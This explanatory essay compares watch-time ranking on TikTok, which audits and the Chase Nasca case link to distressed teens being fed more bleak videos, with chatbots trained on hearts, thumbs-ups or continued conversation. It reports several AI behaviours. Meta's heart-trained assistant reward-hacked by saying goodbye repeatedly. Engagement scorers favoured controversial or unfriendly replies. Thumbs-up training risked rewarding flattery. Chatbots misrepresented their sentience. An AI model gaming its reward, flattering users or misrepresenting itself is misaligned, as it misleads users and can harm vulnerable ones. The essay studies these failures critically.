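# Training chatbots on user approval: what the failure of watch-time ranking teaches

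## How can a system mistake distress for interest?

A recommender picks and orders items, such as videos, for each user based on what it predicts that user will do. Recommenders determine much of what people see on YouTube, TikTok, Facebook and X. Chatbots such as ChatGPT write their answers instead, but the companies that build them also collect users' reactions and use them to shape later answers. The makers of both systems have to infer what people want from their behavior, which can be misleading. Someone in despair may watch a bleak video to the end and not want another. *Seeking Help, Facing Harm* (Jamie, Ghasemian and Hosseinmardi, 2026), an audit of TikTok, warns that a recommender can mistake such passing distress for a lasting interest.

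### How a feed turns behaviour into a ranking

A platform has too many videos to evaluate each one for every user. Arvind Narayanan's *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2023) describes the usual solution. A quick first pass narrows the videos to a few hundred candidates. A slower model then predicts how likely the user is to like, comment on or keep watching each candidate, mostly from how similar users responded to similar items. The software combines these predictions into one score per video and ranks the videos from highest to lowest.

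A leaked document gives TikTok's version of that score. In December 2021 the New York Times reported on "TikTok Algo 101", which engineers in Beijing had written for colleagues without technical training. The employee who leaked it was disturbed by the app's tendency to push users towards "sad" content, according to Gizmodo, and TikTok confirmed that the document was authentic. The formula runs:

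score = P(like) × V(like) + P(comment) × V(comment) + E(playtime) × V(playtime) + P(play) × V(play)

The Times did not define the letters. *What Makes TikTok Tick*, a newsletter article, interprets P as the predicted chance that the user takes an action, E as an estimate of how long the user will watch, and V as the value TikTok puts on each of these. Gizmodo took "playtime" to mean the length of the video. The newsletter's reading is more likely, because TikTok would not need to estimate a video's length, and because its public account of the recommender lists the time a user will spend viewing among its predictions. According to the document, the equation is "highly simplified", though the real one follows the same logic.

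Other platforms use a similar formula. The code that X (2026) published for its "For You" feed predicts fifteen actions, multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds the results. One of these actions is dwell. Dwell time is how long a user stays on an item, which for video is the same as watch time. Blocking, muting and reporting carry negative weights, so a post that a user would probably report ranks lower.

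People choose these weights, and the choice matters. Facebook once gave a reshare thirty times the weight of a like. It then found that viral posts were much more likely to contain misinformation and other harmful content, and in 2020 cut the reshare weight to 1.5.

The predictions rest on past behaviour, some of which is deliberate judgment. Explicit feedback is a judgment the user chooses to give, such as a thumbs-up, a heart or the one-to-five-star ratings Netflix once built its recommendations around. Implicit feedback is behaviour that the system treats as a judgment, such as lingering on a video or returning the next day. Platforms have moved towards implicit feedback, mainly because there is so much more of it. Narayanan estimates that someone who spends an hour a day on TikTok for four years leaves a record of more than half a million videos. In *TikTok's Secret Sauce*, published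 by the Knight First Amendment Institute, he notes that users give hearts on only about 5% of views.

On TikTok, a video starts without the user choosing it, and people will sit through things they would never have clicked on. Watching is therefore weaker evidence than a click that someone wanted a video, even though there is more data on watching.

### When a proxy fails

Watch time is a proxy for interest, meaning something measurable that a system optimises in place of what its makers want. A proxy is useful because a company may want users who are still glad of the app in a year, but it can't use that goal to choose which of 300 videos to show in the next second. Watch time helps with that choice, and the system gets a new measurement after every video.

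A proxy fails when it diverges from the goal and the system keeps optimising it. Ranking by watch time turns a tolerable inaccuracy into a problem, because promoting whatever scores well favours the items for which watch time is a wrong measure of interest. Until about 2012, YouTube ranked videos by how often people clicked on them, and uploaders responded with misleading and sexualised thumbnails. YouTube responded by switching to watch time, which is another proxy. According to *Agentic AI* (2026), it is still an open question whether watch time tracks satisfaction any better, or promotes things that grip people but that they do not value afterwards.

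The failure can fall on distressed people in particular. In an invented example, a recommender shows a bleak clip to 1,000 users, 50 of whom are distressed. Of those 50, 40 (80%) linger on the clip without wanting more like it. Of the other 950, 95 (10%) linger because the subject interests them. Distressed users are 5% of the audience but about 30% of those who linger, and the ranking software counts all 135 cases as interest.

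This proxy is right 95 times out of 135, or about 70% of the time, and an engineer who surveyed the users who lingered would find that most of them did want more. But it is wrong for all 40 distressed users, and an average over all users doesn't show that.

Personalisation then makes things worse. The recommender predicts each user's behaviour from that of people with similar histories. For a new user whose history resembles those of the distressed group, the predicted chance of lingering approaches 80%, compared with 10% for everyone else. The clip therefore scores highest for the people who do not want it. If the platform shows the next bleak clip only to the 135 users who lingered on the first, distressed users make up about 30% of the audience, up from 5%.

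A system can mistake distress for interest even if nobody has labeled the user as distressed. Narayanan points out that recommenders can reconstruct traits such as age, gender or race from viewing records alone, as a side effect of finding patterns in them. They could plausibly pick up low mood in the same way.

Real watch time is also affected by factors the example leaves out. Longer videos collect more of it, and viewers take a few seconds to realise that a clip doesn't interest them. *Mend the Measurement Gap* (2026) lists several methods that correct for one or the other. Neither correction would help here, because the distressed viewer really does watch for a long time. A "Not interested" button would help only if the viewer pressed it, and a person transfixed by something upsetting may well not.

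Anger, like sadness, produces this error. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026) summarises a study of 715 X users that compared the posts in each user's feed with the values that user had stated in a survey. Posts that clashed with a user's values were more likely to be boosted into the "For You" feed than posts that matched them. People reply to posts that anger them, and the ranking counts those replies in the post's favour.

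### How a chatbot learns from its users

A chatbot begins as a network trained on an enormous amount of text to predict the next word or word fragment. At that stage it can continue almost any passage, but it has no consistent manner or rules to follow. Further training, called post-training, gives it both and turns it into an assistant.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how ChatGPT is trained. The company first trains the model on example answers written by people or existing models, then uses reinforcement learning. In this second stage, the model writes answers to a prompt, a set of reward signals rates each answer, and the training process adjusts the model to make answers like the higher-rated ones more likely. The signals cover whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows OpenAI's published rules for model behaviour, and whether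 users like it. Each signal is weighted relative to the others, and these weights play roughly the same role as V in TikTok's formula.

People cannot rate every answer that such training produces, so developers often collect a limited number of human ratings and use them to train a reward model, a second model that predicts how people would rate an answer. They then use the predicted ratings in place of human ones. The predictions are a proxy for human ratings, which are already a proxy for the quality of the answer.

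Once the chatbot is in public use, its users supply feedback too. They give explicit feedback when they press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, attach an emoji to a message in apps that allow it, or pick the better of two answers that an app sometimes shows side by side. Implicit feedback includes asking for a fresh answer to the same question, which tends to count against the first one, and keeping a conversation going for an hour. Developers also watch retention, the share of users who come back after a set number of days. Either kind of feedback becomes an approval signal when the developer counts it in favour of the chatbot's answer.

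Hardly any of this behavior has a single meaning. A user who regenerates an answer may have spotted a mistake or may just be curious about a second attempt. A conversation may run long because it is absorbing, because the chatbot keeps missing the point, or because it is three in the morning and the user has nobody else to talk to.

### Training, selection and release

An approval signal affects users differently depending on where the developer applies it. In training, it acts as a reward, either directly or through a reward model, and changes the model itself. That change then affects people who never rated a response, on subjects the original ratings may not have covered.

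In selection, the chatbot drafts several answers to one message, a reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. This use most resembles a video feed, with drafts in place of candidate videos. It is also the easiest to undo, because it leaves the chatbot's model unchanged and the developer can switch the scoring off.

When a company decides what to release, it compares whole versions of the chatbot, usually in an A/B test. This is a live experiment that gives randomly chosen groups of users different versions and compares their behaviour. OpenAI runs small A/B tests before a launch and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side choices and patterns of use. A version can win because of a trait that nobody meant to train into it, and the company cannot tell from the totals which trait it was. So a company could keep every thumbs-up and every hour of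 conversation out of its training data and still let them shape the chatbot, by releasing whichever version people return to most. OpenAI used thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a release test for its GPT-4o update of April 2025, which it withdrew within days.

Return visits can weigh heavily in the choice of which model to deploy, as Facebook's feed shows. In early 2021 Facebook trained models to recognise posts that surveyed users considered "bad for the world". The first model suppressed objectionable content, but people opened the app less often, so Facebook deployed a weaker one. A short test can also favour the wrong version. Facebook found that sending more notifications raised engagement in the short term but lowered it over a year.

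A user may click thumbs-up because an answer was right or because it was comforting, and the log records the same click for both. Comfort is not a fault in an answer, and a true answer can provide it. But a frightened person may also approve of false reassurance, much as a distressed viewer lingers on a clip that does no good, and a developer counting clicks can't tell these cases apart. Training a chatbot on those clicks could therefore repeat the feed's mistake.

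## What happened to distressed users whose feeds were ranked by watch time?

Most of the evidence is about TikTok. Outsiders can't inspect its ranking software, so researchers open new accounts, linger on bleak videos and record what the feed shows next. Researchers who did this in 2023, 2025 and 2026 were all shown more of these videos. Viewing histories from nearly 900 real users fit that result, as does an internal TikTok review of the account of a 16-year-old who died by suicide.

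### Test accounts that lingered

Amnesty International and its technical partners set up 40 automated TikTok accounts for *Driven into the Darkness* (2023), half in the United States and half in Kenya, and analysed 31 of them. The accounts posed as 13-year-olds, the youngest users TikTok allows, and fell into four groups with different levels of interest in mental health. Each account scrolled for just under an hour a day over ten days, rewatching videos that matched its group's list of words and hashtags and skipping the rest.

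After five or six hours, almost half the videos TikTok showed to accounts with an interest in mental health were about mental health and potentially harmful. That was roughly ten times as many as accounts without that interest received. TikTok carries plenty of sad videos anyway, so without this comparison, a high share would not show that lingering had caused it. Researchers also reviewed 540 of the recommended videos by hand and classed 17% of those from the first hour as potentially harmful, compared with 44% of those from the tenth.

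Feeds filled with mental health videos faster when people did the watching, probably because a person can recognise a relevant video that a list of hashtags would miss. Amnesty's researchers opened new accounts in three countries and rewatched any mental health videos that appeared. In the Philippines, a video of a boy in distress appeared within 67 seconds, and from the twelfth minute 58% of posts were potentially harmful and about anxiety, depression, self-harm or suicide. In the American feed, 57% of videos concerned mental health from a point less than three minutes in. The Kenyan feed took 20 minutes to change, but 72% of its videos over the next 40 minutes concerned mental health struggles, and none of these came from a professional or a recognised organisation.

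Amnesty International (2025) ran a similar test in France, where EU law has required large platforms since 2023 to identify and reduce such risks to children. Researchers opened three TikTok accounts, again as 13-year-olds, and saw videos about sadness or disillusionment within five minutes, before they had shown any preference. They watched these videos, and within 15 to 20 minutes all three feeds were almost entirely about mental health, with up to half the videos depressive. Within 45 minutes, two of the feeds included videos expressing suicidal thoughts. In a separate experiment with automated accounts, the share of sad or depressive videos more than doubled once an account's watch history contained some. TikTok did not respond when Amnesty sent it the main findings.

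TikTok told Amnesty in 2023 that it redirected certain searches to sources of help. That doesn't protect a child who never searches, and in France the feed showed the first sad video unprompted.

Jamie and colleagues came closest to isolating the effect of watch time. In January 2026 they ran 30 new accounts for a week, at 40 videos a day, without liking or following anything. A language model judged whether each video concerned mental health, and the account then followed a fixed rule for how long to watch. Ten accounts stayed an extra 25 seconds on mental health videos and skipped everything else. Ten did the reverse. The last ten gave every video the same six to eight seconds.

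| Behaviour towards mental health videos | Share of the feed about mental health |
|---|---|
| Lingered on them | about 45% |
| Treated them like any other video | about 16–20% |
| Skipped them | about 11–13% |

The experiment also tested whether TikTok responds to what users say they want. On the first day, half the accounts in each group searched for phrases that expressed distress, such as "I feel depressed and lonely". The other half searched for help, with phrases such as "depression help". Among the accounts that lingered, mental health took up about 45% of the feed whichever search they had made, so how long an account watched had far more influence on the amount of material than its search did. The search did affect the mix of videos. Lingering accounts that had asked for help received more supportive videos than potentially harmful ones, while the reverse was true for those that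 had expressed distress. But the accounts that had asked for help still kept receiving potentially harmful videos, including some about suicide and self-harm.

The figures for the amount of mental health material are more reliable than those for harm. When a person checked 100 of the videos, the software scored 77% for recognising the subject but only about 64% for telling harmful videos from supportive ones, on a scale that penalises both missed videos and false alarms. Every account also began with a mental health search, so there was no account without one to compare with. Jamie and colleagues believe the search left a lasting trace in the feeds of accounts that then avoided the subject, but some of the remaining 11–13% may just be what TikTok shows everyone.

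### What real viewing histories add

All these experiments are open to the objection that test accounts do not behave like people. An account that lingers on every mental health video sends a steadier signal than a teenager who also watches football and sometimes falls asleep during a clip. Jamie and colleagues concede that their simulated scrolling may be unrealistic, partly because the software needed about seven seconds to inspect each video. Amnesty's manual accounts have the same problem, since the researchers rewatched videos according to a plan. A figure such as 45% is therefore best read as a measure of how far the recommender goes when the signal is consistent, and is a poor guide to what a typical depressed user sees.

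The objection does not apply to *TikTok's mental health 'rabbit hole'*, a Washington Post analysis from December 2025 carried by The Philadelphia Inquirer. Nearly 900 American users gave the Post their viewing histories, which covered 14.8 million videos. For each video on a topic, the reporters compared the number of videos on that topic among the user's previous 50 with the number among the next 50. They averaged the change separately for videos that users had watched almost to the end and videos they had skipped.

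On average, it took 1.3 skips to cancel the effect of watching one video in full if the video was about cats or politics, and 2.2 if it was about mental health. At those rates, a user who skipped two videos on each topic for every one they watched would see cat videos gradually disappear from their feed while mental health videos kept increasing.

Laura Edelson, a computer scientist at Northeastern University who worked with the Post on related research, suggested that the topic may persist because people want it only some of the time. If so, a skip is weak evidence that someone is done with it, and a recommender that had learned this would be slow to stop showing it. That would be reasonable for most users but bad for someone trying to avoid the topic.

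A TikTok spokesperson said the Post's method was incomplete and didn't reflect how the recommender works. The analysis does have weaknesses. Its users were volunteers, and its mental health category included ADHD and autism, so much of the persistent material may not have been distressing. It also doesn't isolate watch time from other signals, because someone who watches a video to the end may also like it or search for the subject.

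Real feeds can also be much milder than the experimental ones. Amy Russell, a 35-year-old who could not get rid of ADHD videos, found that about one in eleven videos on her feed was about mental health. TikTok's own records include a much heavier case.

### Chase Nasca and the control group

In December 2021 TikTok announced that it was testing ways to avoid showing runs of similar videos about subjects such as sadness, breakups or extreme dieting. According to Tubefilter's *Senators question TikTok over algorithm experiment that denied users protection*, the company described such material as "fine as a single video but problematic if viewed in clusters". This fairly describes the problem the audits later measured. TikTok did not announce that it would withhold the protection from 10% of its American users, about 15 million people.

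Bloomberg revealed the experiment in August 2026, using a confidential TikTok document that a court had sealed. In a follow-up for Bloomberg, *Senators demand answers from TikTok About 'depraved' experiment*, Carville (2026) reports that TikTok randomly assigned the account of Chase Nasca, a 16-year-old from Bayport, New York, to the control group on 25 January 2022. He died by suicide within a month. The document states that the company's protections against filter bubbles, its term for these clusters, "did not take effect on this user by design".

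TikTok wrote the document in March 2023, after Bloomberg's magazine had asked about teenagers' safety. Its staff reviewed the 7,563 videos that Nasca saw in his last two weeks, about 540 a day. According to The Next Web's *TikTok kept a safety fix from 15 million US users "by design"*, 73% had themes such as sadness or mental health struggles but broke none of TikTok's rules, while almost 10% did break them. Perfect enforcement would have removed about 750 videos and left about 5,500 videos with these themes in place. The withheld protection was meant to address the accumulation of such videos, which removing the worst ones individually could not have solved.

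TikTok held the protection back from some users to measure its effect on daily active users and other "core metrics". According to the document, the decision balanced safety against the ability to measure that effect. The test was a backtest, a standard type of A/B test that keeps some users on the old version after others have moved to the new one. TikTok calls the test routine, but it ran for up to a year, and the company's own review recommended cutting future ones to seven days and less than 1% of users. A former leader on TikTok's trust and safety team told Bloomberg that the group was too large and should have excluded minors.

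US senators Blackburn and Blumenthal (2026) sent TikTok 13 questions about the experiment and asked for answers by 1 September. TikTok did not respond when Bloomberg asked about the letter. New York's attorney general also added the experiment to an existing lawsuit against the company. Claims Journal's *TikTok Accused by NY of Running Secret Safety Tests on Teens* (2026) reports that TikTok confirmed in a court filing that some users may keep "the original experience" during its tests. The company denies that this makes the platform less safe for them.

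Nasca's viewing record comes from a real user, not a test account. But it covers only one person, whose account TikTok reviewed because he had died, and it doesn't show how much lower the 73% would have been with the protection switched on. TikTok could measure the protection's effect by comparing the control group's feeds with everyone else's, because it assigned users to that group at random. The senators asked for this comparison.

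### Did the videos make users worse?

The audits show that lingering on distressing material brings more of it. They can't show whether the material worsens anyone's condition, because they used test accounts rather than real people. In studies of real people, heavy viewing and worsening depression could appear together whichever came first, since low mood may make someone linger on bleak videos and bleak videos may lower someone's mood.

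It is not settled whether Nasca's feed contributed to his death. Senator Blackburn described him as a happy boy who had no mental health problems before he was shown the videos. TikTok told Congress in May 2023, two months after reviewing his account, that it did not believe its platform had caused any user's suicide. His parents sued for wrongful death, but in 2025 a judge dismissed the case under Section 230, the American law that protects platforms from liability for what their users post, without ruling on whether the feed played a part. An appeal is pending.

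Some users say the videos harmed them. Kailey Stephen-Lane, who has obsessive compulsive disorder, told the Post that TikTok kept sending her videos about the symptoms that made her anxious. Her symptoms got worse, and she had to stop using the app for a while. Maëlle, an 18-year-old in France, told Amnesty International that seeing other people's self-harm encourages viewers to hurt themselves. Other users benefited. The ADHD videos that Russell no longer wanted had first led her to a diagnosis and to treatment that she says changed her life. A therapist in Arizona told the Post that some clients had come to her because of something they saw on TikTok.

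Personal stories like these are weak evidence about causes, since people can't know how they would have felt without the videos. They are better evidence about whether users wanted what they were watching. The audits couldn't show this because they used programmed accounts, which linger on videos without liking or disliking them. Stephen-Lane pressed "not interested" and the videos kept coming. Luis, a student in Manila with bipolar disorder, told Amnesty International that a video which catches your attention will return "even if you don't like it". He estimated that when he felt low, 80% of his feed was about mental health.

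An experiment that varied feeds at random and then measured how users felt could separate the effect of the videos from the effect of the mood that led people to them. TikTok's backtest used random assignment, but its purpose, according to the document, was to measure the effect on use of the app.

### The sequence behind the failure

Together, the experiments and the users' accounts describe a loop with four steps:

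1. A user lingers on a bleak video, perhaps out of interest, perhaps because they are in distress. The behaviour is ambiguous.
2. The recommender gives it one reading, interest.
3. The feed supplies more videos of the same kind.
4. The user lingers more often, and the recommender counts this as further evidence of interest.

The fourth step can happen without the user getting worse. The accounts that Jamie and colleagues ran followed the same rule all week, and they lingered more often simply because there were more mental health videos to linger on. In that experiment, the share of such videos rose for several days and then levelled off. Unlike a programmed account, a person can be changed by one video in ways that affect how they respond to the next. If bleak videos lower a user's mood, and low mood makes lingering more likely, the loop gets stronger, but nobody has yet demonstrated this.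 Luis gave a simpler reason for watching the videos again, which was that they had started to seem familiar.

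## What happens when a chatbot is trained on reactions or on continued conversation?

Few chatbot companies explain publicly how they use their users' behaviour, but two have published live experiments in which they optimised chatbots for reactions or continued conversation. Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, favoured replies that kept people writing. It reported in 2023 that conversations grew longer and more users came back. Meta trained versions of its assistant to get heart reactions. It reported in 2025 that these versions received more hearts but scored lower on helpfulness and said goodbye too often.

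### Chai: a reply is good if the user writes again

Chai's experiment used GPT-J, a language model that is tiny by current standards. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) first trained it on novels, because ordinary dialogue had made its replies bland. They then needed millions of labelled examples for a reward model that could distinguish engaging replies from dull ones.

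Chai Research considered paid labellers expensive and unreliable, since engagement is harder to judge than accuracy, so it took the labels from users' behaviour. In the simplest version, a reply counted as engaging if the user wrote anything after it. A stricter version that required two more messages from the user worked better.

In a conversation with 11 replies, the simple rule labels the first ten engaging and the last one unengaging. The user may have left because the last reply was dull, or because they had a bus to catch. A reply that annoyed the user into arguing also counts as engaging. Like dwell time, the label treats staying as a sign of liking.

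The reward model learned to predict this label for any reply, given the recent conversation:

R(reply) = P(user writes again, given the reply and the conversation so far)

Chai used these scores only to select replies, not to retrain GPT-J. Each time a user sent a message, GPT-J drafted four replies and the app showed the one with the highest R. The company planned to use reinforcement learning to train the chatbot itself to write replies that score highly.

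Such a scorer can make conversations much longer by finding replies that are only slightly more gripping. Chai's conversations averaged about 11 replies. If users were equally likely to leave after every reply, that average would mean a 9% chance of leaving each time, because the average length is one divided by the chance of leaving. Cutting the chance to 6%, so that three more users in a hundred stay after each reply, would raise the average to between 16 and 17 replies, an increase of about 50%.

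Chai's best result was an increase of up to 70% in average conversation length. Much of the gain came from more training data. Each tenfold increase in training examples added about 11 percentage points, more than twice the benefit of making the reward model ten times larger. The app had plenty of data. Chai Research reported serving over 70 million replies a day, which produced 14 million requests for a different reply and 6 million conversation endings, but only 700,000 star ratings. Choosing among 16 drafts instead of four lengthened conversations by a further 14%, but the company stayed with four because extra drafts cost money and slowed the app.

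The company's main goal was day-30 retention, which counted a new user as retained if they sent at least one message that day. A 30-day test compared three reward models with no reward model, each on a separate group of new users. The first model predicted whether the user would write again, the second whether the user would accept the reply without pressing the button for a new one, and the third whether both would happen.

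| What the reward model predicted | Change in conversation length | Change in day-30 retention |
|---|---|---|
| User writes again | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| User accepts the reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

These are relative changes. If 100 of every 1,000 new users would normally still be active on day 30, a 30.3% increase raises that to about 130.

The paper's summary attributes the 30% rise in retention to the 70% rise in conversation length, but the table doesn't support that. The model that raised retention by 30.3% lengthened conversations by only 16.8%. The model that lengthened conversations most raised retention least, by 12.1%, compared with 24.7% for the model trained on accepted replies. That gap is well outside the margins of error, which were about 4.5 points either way. Chai normally used conversation length to decide which reward models deserved a full retention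 test. On these figures, that rule would have screened out the acceptance label, which raised retention twice as much as the model with the longest conversations.

### What makes people write again

Irvine and colleagues measured how long people talked, but not what the winning replies were like. An experiment with BlenderBot, a public chatbot from Meta, gives some idea. In *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023) took 3.1 million messages that people had sent to the chatbot and trained several scorers on them, each using a different signal. They then used each scorer to pick the best of 20 draft replies.

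When the scorer predicted only whether the user would reply, 24.5% of the drafts it chose were controversial, compared with 17% for the original chatbot, and 12.5% were unfriendly, compared with 9%. Pang and colleagues suggest that such drafts may provoke people into answering. Crowdworkers did not prefer the chosen drafts to the original chatbot's replies. When the scorer predicted a joyful answer of at least five words, 8.5% of the chosen drafts were controversial, half the original chatbot's share, and crowdworkers preferred the chosen drafts to the original replies.

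No live user saw the new replies, and a language model classified them, although it agreed with human experts more than 90% of the time on these traits. Joy is a flawed target too, because a person who wants to talk about a bereavement is unlikely to reply with joy, however good the chatbot's answer. Pang and colleagues note that avoiding controversy could also keep a chatbot away from serious subjects, including ordinary bad news in a user's life.

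Romantic messages are also associated with longer conversations. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) examines the chat logs of heavy chatbot users, some of whom exchanged tens of thousands of messages within months. After the user or the chatbot expressed romantic interest, the rest of the conversation was on average more than twice as long as after other messages. After the chatbot misrepresented its sentience, the rest was more than 50% longer.

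Neither kind of message necessarily caused the extra conversation. People who are in love with a chatbot probably talk to it for longer whatever it writes. But a reward model trained on continuation learns which replies tend to come before another message, from data that doesn't show why the user sent that message. If declarations of love tend to precede long conversations, the model will score them highly whether or not they prolong the conversation.

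### Meta: training for hearts

Users of the Meta AI assistant can press and hold a reply to attach a heart, and they do so for about 0.1% of replies. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts correlated with retention. Users whose first-day rate of hearts was ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This correlation doesn't show that winning more hearts keeps people, because those who already like an assistant may both give hearts and return.

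Meta then trained a reward model, P[Love], to estimate the chance that a reply will receive a heart. It used a million conversations and raised the share with hearts to 10%, since at the natural rate only one example in a thousand would have had one. To check P[Love], Han and colleagues scored ten earlier versions of the chatbot on the same 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that those versions had produced in live tests. Meta could therefore predict before releasing a new version whether users would give it more hearts. But P[Love] was poor at telling factual replies from false ones, and Han and colleagues concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

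Meta then used P[Love] in reinforcement learning, which, unlike Chai's method, changed the chatbot's parameters. Meta combined it with two reward models based on paid annotators' judgments, one for helpfulness, weighted 0.7, and one for safety, weighted 0.3. It then ran an A/B test of three versions of the chatbot that differed only in the weight on P[Love], which was 0, 0.1 or 0.3, with at least a million prompts for each version.

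| Weight on hearts | Hearts received | Helpfulness score | Unsafe replies in safety tests | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | 1.53 | 11.4% | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | 1.46 | 12.8% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 12.7% | 2.8% |

The 28% increase meant about 1,280 hearts per million replies instead of 1,000. The 9.7% increase is much less certain, since its margin of error runs from under 1% to almost 19%. Helpfulness scores fell by over 4% at the lower weight and by 16% at the higher one. Those scores came from the helpfulness reward model, not from users in the live test, and they have no natural zero, so a 16% lower score does not mean the chatbot was 16% less useful. It is clear enough that helpfulness fell, and Han and colleagues regard some such trade-off as unavoidable.

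The change was mostly in tone. Replies became more cheerful and had more exclamation marks, but their length stayed almost the same. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support, and casual chat and companionship. People use a chatbot for these when they want company or comfort, so a warmer tone may well be a real improvement there, provided any advice is sound.

P[Love] also gave lower scores to proper refusals, because users rarely give a heart to a chatbot that declines their request, even when it is right to. Meta tried using a safety classifier to filter these cases out of the training data, but this made little difference. Meta therefore left them in and relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the effect.

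### Why the assistant kept saying goodbye

People often leave a heart reaction as thanks when they end a conversation. In Meta's training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to have one. The chatbot could therefore raise its predicted hearts by saying goodbye, whether or not the conversation was over.

With the weight on hearts at 0.3, the share of replies containing "bye" was almost four times the baseline. When one user typed gibberish, the chatbot said goodbye, and it said goodbye again each time the user typed more. Another high-scoring reply answered a greeting by saying it had been nice chatting. This is reward hacking, because the chatbot raised its measured reward in a way Meta didn't want. Han and colleagues saw no such repetition at the lower weight, but the share of replies containing "bye" still nearly tripled.

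Both versions trained on hearts also ended about half as many replies with a follow-up question. In an example from Han and colleagues, a user says their day is going badly. The original chatbot offered to listen and ended by asking what was on the user's mind. The reply that P[Love] scored higher also offered to listen, but ended by assuring the user that tough times pass and introducing a list of resources. The list might be what someone in danger needs, but someone who wanted to talk would have found it harder to continue the conversation.

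### Approval and continuation pull apart

Chai's reward lengthened conversations, and Meta's seems to have shortened them. Han and colleagues describe a general tendency for the chatbot to close the conversation, and a chatbot that asks half as many questions gives people fewer reasons to write back. The researchers did not publish conversation lengths, so the size of the effect is unknown.

The two experiments used different apps and models, so other things may have contributed, but the signals alone are enough to explain the direction of the results. Suppose a user gets a recipe, says thanks, receives a friendly goodbye, gives it a heart and closes the app. Chai's method would label the goodbye as unengaging because the user wrote nothing after it, so a chatbot trained on that label learns to avoid ending conversations. Meta's method would label the same goodbye as a success because of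 the heart, which teaches a chatbot to end conversations that way.

Chai's star ratings provide similar evidence. Users gave the maximum of four stars to 84% of the replies they rated. A reward model trained to predict four-star replies lengthened conversations by about 1%, which is within the margin of error. One trained to predict at least three stars lengthened them by about 10%, so ratings are somewhat related to how long users stay. But they are a much weaker guide than the continuation label, which gave increases of 50% when Chai had enough data.

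Companies can therefore optimise different kinds of "engagement". Continued conversation is the closer match to watch time, while an approval signal such as a heart is more like a deliberate "like". Each could harm a distressed user who is awake at three in the morning. A chatbot trained on continuation could keep prolonging the conversation, while one trained on approval could cheerfully wish the user good night just as they start to explain what is wrong.

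Neither Chai nor Meta measured how users felt, whether they slept less or saw friends less, or whether they wished they had stopped sooner. Higher retention could mean that people enjoy an app or that they can't leave it alone. Chai's average also left out the longest conversations, where an inability to stop is most worrying. Irvine and colleagues counted only conversations of up to 100 messages because a few enormous ones made the average unstable, which was a reasonable statistical choice. But of the 531,044 conversations they examined from one day in October 2022, 1.2% (more than 6,000) were longer than 500 messages and 0.1% (about 500) were longer than 5,000. The reported increases in length don't show how the reward model affected these conversations.

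### Later systems that learn from users

Meta has since combined the two kinds of signal. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive models for the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Their explicit goal was engagement, which they measured in two ways. Breadth is the average share of days in a test week on which users took part. Depth is how much the users who took part at all engaged over the week, for instance in messages sent. By their count, seven of the eight models Meta released after the public launch in July 2024 raised engagement, by up to 8.8% in breadth and 19.4% in depth.

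Most of the reward in this system came from paid annotators, who compared how engaging replies were. User behaviour entered through two further models, which predicted whether the user would write again within ten minutes and whether they would give a thumbs-up. Meta used both models to help rank draft replies, then trained the next chatbot on the top-ranked ones. A label very like Chai's therefore helped shape the weights of a chatbot with millions of users, rather than only selecting which reply a user saw.

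Nie and colleagues decided against using these predictions directly as rewards in reinforcement learning because the predictions were too easy to hack. Users tend to save their thumbs-up for the final answer rather than give it to a clarifying question, so the thumbs-up model scored a wordy answer above a clarifying question that might have led to a better answer. Thumbs-ups were also common at the end of a conversation, among thanks and flattery, so training on them would reward flattery. Nie and colleagues liken this to the sycophancy that OpenAI found in ChatGPT.

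Other errors came from the context of a reply. Romantic role-play and image generation received thumbs-ups at different rates, so a model could do well by recognising the type of conversation without evaluating the reply. The models also gave too much weight to the user's mood in earlier messages. A mediocre reply could look good because the user was already cheerful, and presumably the reverse could happen with a miserable user.

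Nie and colleagues also cite the failure of their twelfth model as a reason not to use these predictions directly as rewards. A reward model trained on user conversations scored the new chatbot's replies above its predecessor's 70.7% of the time, which suggested it would be a great success. In the live test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Another reward model, trained on conversations with internal testers, scored the new replies higher only 43.7% of the time, and Nie and colleagues now treat such a disagreement as a warning. They also recommend keeping the preference rate below 65%. That limit looks rather arbitrary, since the fourteenth model reached 68.1% and still produced the largest gain in breadth.

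Meta counted the twelfth model as a failure because people used it less. This is a sensible test for overfitting, where a model learns the quirks of its reward instead of what users respond to. It would not detect a chatbot that people use more and that leaves them worse off. Meta screened the models for unsafe content, and Nie and colleagues list well-being among the purposes of the product, but their results don't include a measure of well-being.

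MiniMax's *Worlds to Dream, Stories to Live* describes similar trouble with the model behind its role-play apps, Talkie and Xingye. When MiniMax trained on raw signals, such as number of turns, session length, or likes, its models drifted towards controversial or "clickbait" content, or towards an average style that suited nobody in particular. It now collects the signals from a large team of annotators who use the apps in place of ordinary users, and corrects for differences in their habits. It also discards any signal attached to a reply that fails a basic quality check, since someone may, for example, enjoy a reply because it is broken and funny.

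MiniMax found that the length of a session predicted satisfaction well, and that the number of turns predicted it less well. This is some evidence for using time spent as a proxy for satisfaction, at least for fiction. But annotators at work do not rely on a character for company, as some users do, and satisfaction at the end of a session may not last. MiniMax also found that users pressed the regenerate button most at turning points in a story, such as a confession of love, to get the moment exactly right. This complicates Chai's labels, which would have counted those replies as bad.

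None of these companies reports training a chatbot directly on retention. Chai and Meta used retention to compare models or to choose a signal. Han and colleagues warn that a reward model has difficulty predicting retention because it is so distant from any single reply, but they list it among the signals they would like to explore.

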